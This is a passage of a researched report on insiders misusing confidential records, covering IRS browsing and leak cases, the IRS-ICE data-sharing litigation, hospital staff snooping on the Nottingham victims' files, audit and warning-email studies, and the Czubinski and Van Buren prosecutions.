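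Employees who open the wrong file by accident can fill in a form the same day and give it to their manager. The IRS keeps the form for six years. The manager's signature does not authorize the access, and investigators may still look into it. But honest employees can record a mistake before anyone asks about it, and a later claim of a typing error is less convincing from someone who never filed the form.

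Every employee and contractor, including those who never handle taxpayer data, must take a briefing on UNAX each year and certify that they have done so. Managers must remove access from anyone who does not. *Security of Taxpayer Information* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that employees had met the IRS's goal of 97 percent completion for training on protecting taxpayer data, but fewer than 75 percent of contractors had completed theirs. The IRS had no goal for contractors until September 2023, when it set one of 90 percent. Their completion rate rose the next year.

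### How suspicious searches come to light

IRS systems that hold taxpayer data are supposed to send their logs to a central store. GAO's *IRS Security of Taxpayer Information* (2022) describes how the IRS cybersecurity office analyzes reports of who opened which accounts and works with managers to find out whether the access was valid. A separate group at TIGTA checks employees' access to taxpayer accounts for improper searches. Other cases begin with reports from colleagues, who have a duty to speak up, or from members of the public.

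TIGTA's investigators then interview the taxpayer and the employee's supervisor and review the employee's other searches. If the evidence is strong enough, they refer the case to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. They also send their findings to the IRS, where the employee's managers, advised by the personnel office, decide whether there was a violation and what the penalty should be.

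This is a stronger arrangement than Minnesota's, because an outsider gathers the evidence, although the decision still returns to the employee's superiors.

The analysts can review only the logs they receive. In December 2022 GAO found that the IRS had left seven tax processing systems out of the inventory it uses to monitor for UNAX. By May 2026 the IRS had added two and planned to add the other five in June. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the IRS's equipment-tracking system moved to the cloud in November 2024, but its logs never reached the central store because the staff who run the store did not know the system existed.

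### What the investigations found

Between fiscal years 2012 and 2021, the IRS closed 1,694 unauthorized access (UNAX) cases against its employees, according to GAO. It confirmed a violation in 462, or 27 percent, and could not prove one in 852. The remaining 380 were unresolved because the employee left before a decision.

The unresolved cases make the 27 percent hard to interpret. The IRS confirmed violations in 35 percent of the cases it decided. At that rate, the 380 unresolved cases would include about 134 more violations. The true number may be higher, since guilty employees have more reason to leave, and the average case took 464 days, which gave them plenty of time to do so. The IRS had closed its specialized UNAX unit around 2015, and most of the staff with the relevant expertise had retired by 2017.

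The confirmed violations come to about 46 a year, or about one for every 1,900 of the roughly 86,600 employees with access to sensitive systems in 2023. The rate among police users of Minnesota's driver website in 2012 was 15 times as high. The IRS's stricter rules and constant monitoring may have discouraged browsing. But the comparison is rough, because the IRS counted only willful violations and neither agency knows its detection rate.

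GAO also found that employees with less than six years at the IRS made up 22 percent of staff but committed about 16 percent of the violations. Those with at least 21 years also committed fewer than their share, so violations were most common among mid-career employees. GAO saw no clear trend by length of service. Differences in jobs may explain the pattern, because employees who answer taxpayers' questions all day have far more chances to browse than those who seldom open an account. Still, the figures show that misuse is not mainly a problem of new recruits whom a better check would have screened out.

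IRS policy generally requires managers to propose dismissal for every confirmed violation, but they can settle on a lesser penalty. The IRS dismissed 105 of the 462 violators and suspended 243, while 35 resigned. Most of the other 79 received milder penalties, such as reprimands or counseling.

The IRS must also notify the taxpayer when it proposes to discipline the employee. In fiscal year 2021, it notified 51 people about 11 violations. Most state police databases have no comparable system for notifying victims.

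### Why prosecutors decline

Criminal charges are rare. TIGTA investigated 1,028 cases of improper access or disclosure between fiscal year 2018 and July 13, 2023. It did not refer 380 of them to prosecutors, sometimes because it had disproved the allegation or found that the access was accidental. (These are different from the 380 unresolved cases that GAO counted.) Prosecutors declined 642 of the 648 cases that TIGTA did refer.

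The Washington Times (2024) reported that prosecutors had refused to bring charges in all but six cases. TIGTA wrote that prosecutors had either accepted those six or not yet decided on them, so fewer than six may have been charged by then. GAO reported that over the longer period from 2012 to 2021, the Justice Department accepted 35 of 2,043 referrals, and 24 of the 35 ended in a guilty outcome.

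TIGTA sends most cases to one of about 93 US Attorney's Offices, each with its own criteria for prosecution. Prosecutors commonly consider how many times the employee looked, why, and whether they passed the information on. Someone who looked up a neighbor once and told nobody is therefore unlikely to face charges. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, so a trial would achieve little that dismissal could not.

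The low rate may partly reflect weak evidence in the referrals. Over the ten years when TIGTA made 2,043 of them, the IRS confirmed only 462 UNAX violations. The two counts are not directly comparable because the referrals include improper disclosures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that in many declined cases even the IRS did not find enough proof to discipline the employee. The newspaper's description of the referred cases as substantiated and willful was probably too strong.

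The refusals still matter for deterrence, because an employee caught browsing faces a real chance of suspension but almost no chance of a criminal record.

### The Littlejohn leak

The most damaging known misuse of IRS records in recent years was by a contractor, and GAO's count of 1,694 cases excludes contractors. Charles Littlejohn, a consultant working at the IRS, took the tax data of Donald Trump, who was then president, and of thousands of the country's wealthiest people, and gave it to news organizations. One of them, ProPublica, announced in June 2021 that it had data covering more than 15 years and published a series of articles about how little tax some of these people paid. In 2023 Littlejohn admitted what he had done, and in January 2024 a court sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum for a single count of unauthorized disclosure.

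According to The Washington Times, he reached the president's records through indirect searches and then moved the data out by a route that the IRS's blocks on file sharing did not cover. Both methods got past controls built for other kinds of misuse. A system that looks for employees who open a relative's account is poorly suited to catching someone who works with a database of millions of taxpayers. Once the data had left the IRS's systems, the search log could not record who saw it.

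Better vetting would probably not have stopped him. The checks on contractors can reveal a conviction, bad debts, unpaid taxes or earlier misconduct at the IRS. They are not designed to discover that an applicant thinks certain people's tax returns should be public, or that he would go to prison to publish them. This is true whether he formed the plan before he applied or after he started work. A politically motivated leak also lacks the warning signs that investigators associate with selling records, such as debt.

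Limits on what one person can extract are more promising. TIGTA's investigators proposed restricting data transfers within the IRS, disabling external storage and logging access to every area that holds sensitive data. The IRS replied in June 2024 that it had made it much harder to copy data to removable drives or email it out, and had modernized its logs. TIGTA reported these statements without verifying them. Since July 2022 some employees have also needed a senior executive's approval to access taxpayer information.

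### Access that outlasts the job

Littlejohn's job required access at the time, but other people keep access after they no longer need it. In July 2023, TIGTA found 279 people who still had access to at least one sensitive system although IRS records showed they had left the agency. The IRS had already cut off their network access, which TIGTA (2025) noted reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. A separate audit, TIGTA's *Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment* (2024), found a similar failure with contractors' staff.

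The problem became much larger in 2025, when the government encouraged federal employees to resign. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) counts 31,273 IRS employees who left or accepted an incentive to leave in the year to January 2026. Many took an offer that put them on leave until their resignation took effect. TIGTA found that nearly 21,500 people were on such leave in June 2025, and about 17,000 of them could still get into the IRS network. More than 14,000 still had access to at least one sensitive system, about 50 times the number of lingering accounts two years earlier. At first the IRS also had no policy of collecting or disabling their identity cards, which are used to enter buildings and log in.

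These employees had all passed vetting, but they had no work to do and so no authorized purpose for any search. The IRS had told TIGTA in 2024 that it now removed network access automatically when someone left the agency. That safeguard would not have helped here if the personnel system still listed people on leave as employees, as seems likely.

TIGTA also examined the laptops, phones and other devices of about 22,000 people who left the IRS between April and July 2025. In April 2026, the IRS still could not find 594 of the devices, according to MeriTalk. The missing devices had not been erased and may contain taxpayer data. Of 52 departing employees who used their own phones or computers for work, 23 kept their access through those devices until TIGTA raised the issue. For both groups, the IRS provided evidence that the former employees had not used its network after leaving.

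The same weakness appeared in a newer system that combines data from across the agency and holds more than 360 million individual taxpayer records. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) reports that some users kept access after the IRS had withdrawn their permission. The permissions software was supposed to alert the team running the system, but nobody had set up the alerts correctly. Some of these users logged in, though the logs showed no unauthorized access to taxpayer records.

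Lingering access should be the easiest of these problems to solve, because nobody has to judge a user's motives. The login system only has to be updated on the day the person's work ends.

### The agreement with immigration authorities

Browsing, leaking and using an old login all break the IRS's rules, but the government can also change how it uses tax records. In April 2025 the Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, agreed to give taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the country illegally. IRS staff who carried out the agreement were doing work their managers assigned, so the briefings, log reviews and penalties for UNAX did not prevent it.

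Tax records are confidential by law, with listed exceptions. The government based the IRS's agreement to share taxpayer data with ICE on section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code, which lets the IRS give certain information to federal officers for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The agreement covered people under investigation for crimes such as staying in the country after a final order to leave. The acting IRS commissioner resigned over the agreement, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Watchdog report flags security risks in the IRS-ICE taxpayer data-sharing deal*.

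In June 2025 ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. By August the IRS had supplied 47,289, or 3.7 percent. For comparison, the IRS notified 51 taxpayers about browsing violations from fiscal year 2021.

The IRS wrote a program to compare ICE's list with its own records. About 90 percent of the matches relied on a name and a taxpayer number. The law also requires the requesting agency to supply the person's address, but the program checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could be a ZIP code. TIGTA's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026) found that the program accepted entries such as "Failed to provide" followed by a nonexistent ZIP code. A judge later observed that "Don't Care 12345" would have been enough, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk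 Addresses*.

The program was also too strict when ICE had not supplied a taxpayer number. The name and address then had to match exactly, so "Avenue" in one file and "Ave" in the other could prevent a match. The IRS estimated that fewer than 5 percent of the 47,289 releases, at most about 2,360, were based on incomplete addresses. It told the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency, about the problem in January 2026, after TIGTA had raised it.

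A 2023 IRS review found weaknesses in ICE's protection of tax data, and some were still unfixed when the IRS gave ICE the addresses. ICE missed three consecutive deadlines for a plan to fix them. The plan it submitted in July 2025, after the agreement, had no completion dates, and ICE had not provided the next update by May 2026. TIGTA made no recommendations, partly because of the pending lawsuits, and did not examine whether the agreement was legal. TIGTA's later report, *The IRS Cannot Readily Identify All Federal Tax Information Data-Sharing Agreements* (2026), suggests that the IRS would struggle to list everyone who receives its tax data.

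The strongest argument for the agreement is the wording of the law. Section 6103(i)(2) limits what the IRS may release, but it expressly excludes a taxpayer's identity, including the address, from the most protected information. On this reading, the IRS may provide an address in response to any valid request, and nothing in the text limits how many requests an agency may make. The government also argued that an officer could be "personally and directly" engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at an agency's data. On appeal it added that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury that would let them sue, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*.

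The courts have partly agreed. The rulings below come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | District court, Washington, D.C. | Refused to block the agreement |
| November 2025 | District court, Washington, D.C., in a different case | Barred the IRS from sharing more data with ICE except in strict compliance with the law |
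| February 5, 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | Barred ICE and its parent department from using the data they had received |
| February 24, 2026 | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Upheld the refusal of May 2025 |
| September 8, 2026 | Appeals court, D.C. Circuit | Upheld the order of November 2025 |

The two appeals rulings address different questions, though they look contradictory. In February the judges considered the agreement as written and called the statute "crystal clear" in allowing the release of addresses. In September a panel of the same court considered what the IRS had actually done. It found that the matching program probably broke the law by not requiring ICE to supply an address and not limiting the data to people working on the investigations. One ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses.

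According to the *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), the district judge had also faulted the IRS for abandoning its policy of strict confidentiality without explaining why or considering the taxpayers who had relied on it. All of these are preliminary rulings about who is likely to win, so the cases could still end differently.

FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) reported that the appeals court called the complaint that the order hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The court also warned that government staff could face civil and criminal penalties for willfully and unlawfully disclosing tax information. An IRS employee who follows an improper agency instruction may therefore be at personal risk.

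The government's appeal against the Massachusetts order reached the First Circuit in October. At the hearing, judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it obtain almost anyone's tax records, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

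## Hospital records and a trial of warning emails

Hospitals cannot limit staff to the files for their assigned work, as the IRS does, because nobody knows in advance which staff a patient will need. Someone who arrives unconscious may need a nurse, two doctors, a radiographer and a pharmacist within an hour, and a doctor who cannot see that the patient takes a blood thinner may kill them.

Hospitals therefore let most clinical staff open almost any patient's file. Nottingham University Hospitals, an NHS trust (a body that runs public hospitals in England), has about 19,000 employees. Its medical director told a public inquiry in *First Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026) that what a login can open there depends on the employee's job, not on the patient. Even for planned care, the trust cannot list everyone who will need a record. Fabbri and LeFevre pointed out in *Explanation-Based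 Auditing* (2011) that medical students and trainee doctors may change departments every week, so a list of permissions would soon be out of date.

This leaves the search log as the main control. Federal privacy rules require American hospitals to keep one, according to *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care*.

### Break-the-glass prompts

Some hospitals use a control called "break the glass", after the pane that covers a fire alarm. A user without ordinary access to a record must select or type a reason before the system opens it. The system logs the override for later review, as *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes. The delay is only a few seconds because nobody else has to approve the access, whereas at the FBI a lawyer or supervisor must agree.

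The prompt works best if staff rarely need it. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff used the emergency override to open about half of 100,000 patient records. About 45 percent of all users (12,298 people) did so. When overrides are this common, each one is weak evidence of misuse and reviewers have too many to check. The prompt may still deter curious employees, who have to lie to get past it.

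Nottingham had no such prompt in 2023. Its main record system could hide a patient's address and contact details, but other hospital systems could not process the hidden entries, and the trust thought this was unsafe. Staff saw two warnings when they logged in to the main system, but no message when they opened a patient's file. One of the warnings stated that viewing the records of patients not in their care was a breach, and that the trust could audit everything they did.

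### The victims of the Nottingham attacks

On June 13, 2023, a man killed three people in Nottingham and seriously injured three others. All six were taken to the trust's emergency department. The trust took no special steps to protect their records, and for almost 16 months it did not know that staff had been looking at them.

Nottingham University Hospitals found out after a solicitor for the bereaved families asked a different trust, which runs mental health services in the area, who had opened the victims' files. In October 2024 the mental health trust asked Nottingham University Hospitals to check its log, but only for the mental health trust's staff. The hospital's data protection office reported that none of them appeared and closed the case. In December the mental health trust identified a doctor who worked for both organizations. The log showed that this doctor had opened all three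 dead victims' files six days after the attack, during a night shift in acute medicine.

A senior doctor at the hospital did not go through the log for everyone who had opened the files until February 2025. The *Second Witness Statement of Dr Manjeet Shehmar* (2026) puts the number at 98. Each person's manager interviewed them and filled in a six-page form, and a panel compared the answers with shift patterns and lists of the staff who had treated the victims. The panel cleared 50 people and sent the other 48 to an outside investigator. A barrister later reviewed the 50 cleared cases and found no reason to reopen any.

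In May 2026 the trust dismissed 11 people and took action against 14 others, according to West Bridgford Wire's *NUH sacks 11 staff after Nottingham attacks victims’ records accessed inappropriately*. That is about a quarter of those who had opened the dead victims' files. Cedar News' *NHS data breaches a 'disgrace', says health secretary* (2026) reported that dismissals had reached 15 by October and that the health secretary had called the breaches a "disgrace".

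The trust did not think to check who had opened the survivors' files until two survivors' solicitors asked in March 2025. By February 2026 it had finished initial interviews with 139 employees who had opened those files. It cleared 79 and sent the other 60 for formal investigation.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, took no action over the dead victims because the law it enforces protects only living people. It suggested that the trust consider going to the police. Doctors and nurses still owe a duty of confidentiality to patients who have died, but the regulator does not enforce that duty.

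None of these employees could easily claim ignorance of the rules, because the trust trained its staff in data security every year, told new employees in capital letters not to look up family, friends or colleagues, and ran a poster campaign in 2022 after earlier incidents. Similar cases keep occurring elsewhere. About 40 staff at a Cambridgeshire hospital opened an injured child's records without proper justification, according to SC Media's *NHS staff warned of jail time for unauthorized patient data access* (2026). In September, a trust in eastern England suspended ten people or removed them from duty over access to the records of a child who had died, according to The News International's *Ten NHS staff suspended after unauthorised access to medical records* (2026).

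Since early 2025 the trust has checked the log for the victims' files every two weeks and found no more improper viewing. This is encouraging, but staff know the trust is watching those six files, and the checks provide little evidence about other patients' files. Shehmar doubted that the trust could review everything by hand, since its systems add around 350 million database rows a day. She also thought an automatic check would need clinical knowledge to judge whether an employee's role fitted a patient's condition. The trust has nevertheless agreed to buy monitoring software that a neighboring trust already uses.

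### How software looks for a link

The Nottingham panel was trying to find out whether anything connected each employee with the patient. Software can do part of this work. Fabbri and LeFevre built and tested a program on one week of the log at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which contained about 4.5 million viewings by 12,000 users. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program takes one entry from the log, for example a nurse who opened a patient's file on Monday.
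2. It searches the hospital's other records for something that connects the two, such as an appointment, a visit or a note that the nurse wrote about the patient.
3. If it finds nothing, it looks for a connection through a colleague. The patient may have had an appointment with a doctor who works with the nurse. Hospitals seldom record who works with whom, so the program infers teams from the log by grouping people who often open the same files. A file that few people open counts for more.
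4. It also accepts an earlier viewing of the same file by the same person as an explanation.
5. Whatever remains unexplained goes to a human reviewer.

The program explained over 94 percent of viewings. This figure overstates how well it works, because most viewings are repeats and the fourth step explains those automatically. An employee who opens a neighbor's file on Monday for no good reason has an "explanation" for opening it again on Tuesday. The better test is whether the program can explain an employee's first viewing of a given patient's file.

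| Links the program could use | First viewings explained | Same, leaving out patients with no other data |
|---|---|---|
| A direct link, such as an appointment with the viewer | 34% | 42% |
| Two kinds of record combined | 51% | 65% |
| Inferred teams as well | 73% | 89% |

Even the best version left 27 percent of first viewings unexplained, though most of these were probably legitimate. Viewings by nurses who set up intravenous lines throughout the hospital were among the hardest to explain, because the data did not record why they had seen each patient.

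The program can also clear a viewing that it should have flagged. To measure this, Fabbri and LeFevre added fake viewings to the log by pairing employees with patients at random. When the program used appointments, visits, notes and teams, about 93 percent of the first viewings it explained were real. When they added laboratory, medication and radiology records, it explained more first viewings, but only 66 percent of all those it explained were real. If the test contained as many fakes as real first viewings, the program with the added records found an innocent explanation for nearly four in ten of the fakes.

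Real snooping is probably harder to detect than randomly generated fake lookups, because people tend to look up colleagues, relatives and patients in the news. An emergency nurse who opened the Nottingham victims' files out of curiosity would have worked with the people who treated them, so the program would probably have cleared the lookup.

It would also have left many viewings to review, since 6 percent of a week's viewings at Michigan is about 270,000. The software can shorten the list and put the most unusual cases first, but people still have to investigate them.

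This approach can pick out a single improper viewing, such as a nurse looking up a former boyfriend once. Flock's automated audit relies largely on unusual patterns, which one viewing doesn't create. Fabbri, who later founded a company that sells auditing software, argued in Healthcare IT News' *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says* that the industry should pay less attention to the number of viewings and more to their context. Researchers still rarely test such methods on real hospital logs, according to *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns*, so the Michigan error rates are more informative than their age suggests.

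### The email trial

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a test of a very cheap response to improper viewing of patient records, a warning email, at an unnamed large academic medical center. Between January 1 and July 31, 2018, the center's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the file of a patient they were not treating. The hospital later confirmed that all of these viewings were breaches.

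The researchers randomly selected 219 of the employees to receive an email on the night of the viewing. It said that the hospital had identified them as having opened a patient's record without a known work reason, and that this was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital waited until the trial was over to discipline all 444 employees.

| | Emailed | Not emailed |
|---|---|---|
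| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further improper viewings | 4 | 326 |
| Of these, same patient as before | 4 | 313 |

If the emailed employees had reoffended at the same rate as the others, about 88 of them would have done so instead of four. Jiang and colleagues call the email 95 percent effective at preventing repeat offenses.

The study counted repeat breaches only until the end of July, so it could follow someone flagged in January for almost seven months but someone flagged in late July for only a few days. This should not favor either group much, since the hospital flagged people in both groups throughout the period. But the trial was too short to show whether the effect lasts for years. The four emailed employees who reoffended did so 20 to 70 days after their first breach.

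The paper is labeled a nonrandomized trial, but its text describes the employees as randomly selected and does not explain how. The paragraph on statistics describes a comparison of hospitals' Medicaid costs, which must be left over from a different study. One of the three authors works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records. These flaws are unlikely to account for the gap between 2 and 40 percent, but it would be good for another hospital to repeat the trial, preferably without a vendor involved.

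In the group without emails, 96 percent of repeat viewings were of the same patient the employee had viewed before. These employees kept going back to one person's file, perhaps to follow a relative's or colleague's illness. Most of the employees who received an email stopped once they knew that someone had noticed. The Nottingham staff had received many general warnings, including one at login, whereas the email was about something the employee had done that day. It carried no penalty, although the people who received it had good reason to fear one.

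The trial did not test whether the emails prevent first offenses, because everyone in it had already committed one. A hospital might hope that word of the emails would discourage others, but the researchers did not measure this. They also did not report how many people worked at the center, so readers cannot calculate what share of staff the 444 offenders were. The trial provides little evidence about employees who look up many different patients, because the group without emails had only 13 repeat viewings of a new patient, too few to tell whether an email would have prevented them.

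The trial also compared the email with doing nothing, but most hospitals that catch an employee misusing records would at least have a manager speak to them. A conversation might work as well as an email, though it would take more time and probably happen later.

The trial is weak evidence about determined misuse. The monitoring system could count only the viewings it detected, so an employee who got the email and then asked a colleague to look, or borrowed a login, would appear to have stopped. Some people also continue after much stronger warnings, as the officer in Shively allegedly did after a court issued an order of protection against him.

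## Two prosecutions that failed: Czubinski and Van Buren

When warnings and discipline fail, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but they need a law that covers what the person did. Federal courts overturned the convictions of an IRS employee in Boston and a police sergeant in Georgia, who both had valid credentials, although both had plainly broken their employers' rules. In both cases the judges worried that the government was turning ordinary workplace violations into federal crimes.

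### An IRS employee who looked people up

Richard Czubinski answered taxpayers' questions at the IRS office in Boston. His password let him open the tax return of almost anyone in the country, though IRS rules allowed him to open only those he needed for his work. The search log showed that in 1992 he had also looked up people who interested him for other reasons. The First Circuit's *United States v. Czubinski* (1997), the appeals court's opinion, lists several of them:

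- an assistant district attorney who was prosecuting his father
- the campaign committee of a man who had beaten him in an election for Boston's city council
- a woman he had dated a few times
- two people involved in the presidential campaign of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader

Czubinski belonged to a local Klan chapter. An acquaintance testified that Czubinski had talked at a party about building "dossiers" on people in the white supremacist movement.

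A grand jury indicted Czubinski in 1995 on ten counts of wire fraud and four of computer fraud. The trial judge dismissed one count because prosecutors had not ruled out that the taxpayer had asked for the search. The jury convicted him on the other 13 after a four-day trial, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *IRS Employee Convicted of Unlawfully Accessing Tax Information* (1995). In February 1997 the appeals court reversed all the convictions.

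Wire fraud requires a scheme to deprive someone of something. Prosecutors argued that Czubinski had deprived the IRS of its property, the confidential information. The judges agreed that information can be property, but held that simply looking at it does not deprive the owner of anything. Either the owner must suffer some definite harm or the person looking must intend to gain from the information. There was no evidence that Czubinski had printed, written down or shared anything, and one remark at a party was not enough to prove a plan he had taken no steps to carry out.

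Prosecutors also argued that he had deprived the public of his honest services, a theory they normally use against officials who take bribes or steal public money. The court replied that nobody had bribed him and that he had apparently done his job adequately. The IRS had told staff in a 1994 memo that unauthorized searches would probably lead to penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal. The judges saw no sign that Congress had wanted to make such searches a federal felony as well.

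The computer fraud counts failed because the law required proof that Czubinski had obtained "anything of value", and he had only satisfied his curiosity. The judges also wrote that he had "unquestionably exceeded authorized access" to the computer, a reading of the law that the Supreme Court rejected 24 years later in Van Buren.

The fraud laws were poorly suited to Czubinski's conduct because they depended on what the IRS had lost, but the people he had wronged were the taxpayers.

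### The browsing act

Less than six months after the ruling, on August 5, 1997, the president signed the Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act. The act makes it a crime for an employee to willfully inspect a return or other tax record without authority, whether on paper or on a screen. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the employee took property, gained anything or planned to use the information.

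Browsing is only a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year in prison, compared with five years for wire fraud when prosecutors charged Czubinski. According to the IRS, a convicted employee or contractor must also lose their job. Taxpayers can sue for damages, and the agency has to tell them if a grand jury indicts someone for looking at their records.

Prosecutors in Boston later used the new offense against another IRS employee. The Department of Justice's *Former IRS Employee Sentenced for Unauthorized Accessing of Taxpayer Records* (2003) reports that a former customer service representative received two years' probation and mental health counseling for accessing and inspecting tax records without authorization. Such cases are rare because prosecutors decline nearly all the IRS cases that investigators refer to them.

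### A police sergeant who sold a search

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login to a license plate database and had been trained in the rules for using it. A local man whom he had been warned to avoid asked him to find out whether a certain plate belonged to an undercover officer. The man was secretly working with the police, and the plate was fictitious. Van Buren ran the search for $5,000, and a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*.

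The sergeant was charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The act defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain". Prosecutors argued that the sergeant was not entitled "so" to obtain the information on this plate because he was entitled to search for plates for police work but not for money.

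Appeals courts had disagreed for years about whether breaking an employer's policy was enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, Ohm counts three that said it was and three that said it was not.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court sided with the sergeant by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion depends heavily on the word "so". Mann explains in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law* that she took it to refer back to the only method the definition had already mentioned, using a computer. An employee who may read a file on paper, but whose login does not cover the electronic copy, would therefore commit a crime by opening the electronic copy. The sergeant's login did cover license plate data, so he was entitled to obtain it by computer.

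Under the government's reading, "so" would also cover limits in other laws, workplace policies or private contracts. An employee who could lawfully open a folder for work could then commit a crime by opening it for a forbidden purpose. Barrett saw no basis in the definition for including those limits.

She also wanted the act's two offenses to work the same way. In what the opinion calls a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a court asks whether an outsider can enter a computer system, or whether an insider can enter a particular part of it. The government did not claim that a person's purpose decides whether they have entered a system "without authorization", and it did not explain why purpose should matter only for the other offense.

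### Ordinary rule-breaking and the dissent

The majority was also concerned that the government's reading would criminalize what Barrett called a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". Many employers allow staff to use their computers only for business, and websites set terms of use. If breaking any of these rules were a crime, the law would cover people who shop online at work, exaggerate on a dating profile or use a false name on Facebook.

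The government denied that its reading went that far, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, agreed. Megan Iorio, the group's counsel, told the ABA Journal that a business-use-only policy has nothing to do with protecting the information on the computer. On this view, a court could punish the sergeant for misusing a confidential database without punishing an employee who checks sports scores. The distinction is sensible, but the statute's definition covers any information in a computer, so courts would have had to draw most of that distinction themselves.

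Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two colleagues, dissented on the basis of property law, which has long punished people who go beyond what an owner has agreed to. He wrote that a valet may take a car to park it but not for a joyride. He also argued, according to The Daily Signal's *High Court Gets It Right*, that someone who may enter land for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another. Thomas accepted that criminalizing common activity was uncomfortable but did not think this allowed judges to change a statute. He noted that federal law already punishes trivial things, such as letting a horse eat grass on federal land.

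Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work the majority cited, replied that few people ride horses on federal land but most people use hundreds of computers a day. He also noted that violations of the computer law can easily become felonies, for example when someone breaks a website's terms to make money.

The government had better support in the law's history. In 1984 a House committee called people with authorized access the greatest threat to computer systems. The cases at police departments and the IRS show that the committee was right to worry about insiders, but its warning does not establish that Congress wrote a law broad enough to punish them.

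### What the federal law still covers

After Van Buren, the federal computer crime law does not cover people who misuse records that their own login lets them open. *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (Kerr, 2021) describes the law as a trespass law, which applies when someone gets past a closed gate. An officer who uses a colleague's password may still violate the law, because a password check is the clearest example of a gate.

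Former employees whose accounts are still open are a harder case, because their permission has ended but the system still lets them in. In a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether only a technical barrier can make access unauthorized or whether a contract or policy can too.

Other federal laws may apply to particular kinds of misuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that taking a bribe is illegal whatever the official does in return. Bribery law can therefore be used against officers who sell records, but most officers accused of misusing plate readers were allegedly following someone for their own reasons.

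### Laws written for particular records

Prosecutors therefore depend on laws about particular kinds of records, or on whatever general offenses their state has. The laws below differ in what they cover and what a prosecutor has to prove.

| Law | What it covers | What makes a search an offense | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer Browsing Protection Act | Federal tax records | Willful inspection without authority | Up to one year in prison and a $1,000 fine |
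| Driver's Privacy Protection Act | Personal information from state motor vehicle records | Knowingly obtaining it for a use the act does not permit | A fine; victims can also sue |
| Georgia's plate-reader law | Plate-reader data | Misuse of the data | Misdemeanor "of a high and aggravated nature" |
| Kansas's computer crime law | Computers in general | Exceeding "the limits of authorization" and, for example, copying or disclosing data | Varies |
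| Idaho's plate-reader law | Plate-reader data | No offense of its own | Discipline, or prosecution under another law |

The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts the use of the names, addresses, photographs and other personal details that people give to motor vehicle agencies. Unlike the federal computer law, it depends on the searcher's purpose, so an officer with a valid login can violate it. The criminal penalty is only a fine, but a victim can sue for at least $2,500 in damages. The Minnesota plaintiffs sued under this law, and many of their lawsuits failed for lack of proof of the searchers' purpose. The law probably does little for people whom officers track with plate readers, since a camera's record of a passing car does not come from a motor vehicle agency.

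State computer laws can be broader than the federal one. The Kansas law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers people who exceed their authorization and also copy, disclose or take something, or do some other listed act. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* describes a police lieutenant in Kechi, Kansas, who tracked his former wife with Flock cameras. He pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking and got 18 months' probation. An officer in Niceville, Florida, who had run 192 improper searches, got probation after pleading no contest to computer misuse, stalking and battery.

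Officers who received heavier sentences did much more than search. A former California deputy got six years in prison after a jury convicted him on ten charges, including stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data. Prosecutors said he had also followed his former fiancée around town and hidden a camera in her roommate's bathroom. Officers who only search may not be charged. A Wisconsin deputy who ran a colleague's plate 16 times in one day lost his job but has faced no criminal charges.

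### The sheriff Idaho could not prosecute

In July 2025 a lieutenant in Jerome County, Idaho, noticed hundreds of plate-reader searches for one vehicle, all labeled "test". The sheriff had run them, and the vehicle was his wife's. East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife's vehicle* reports that he searched for it more than 700 times between early July and mid-September. His chief deputy reported the searches to the state attorney general's office. The sheriff said he was testing the system's reliability before deciding on a contract, although the department normally used the county's own vehicles for tests.

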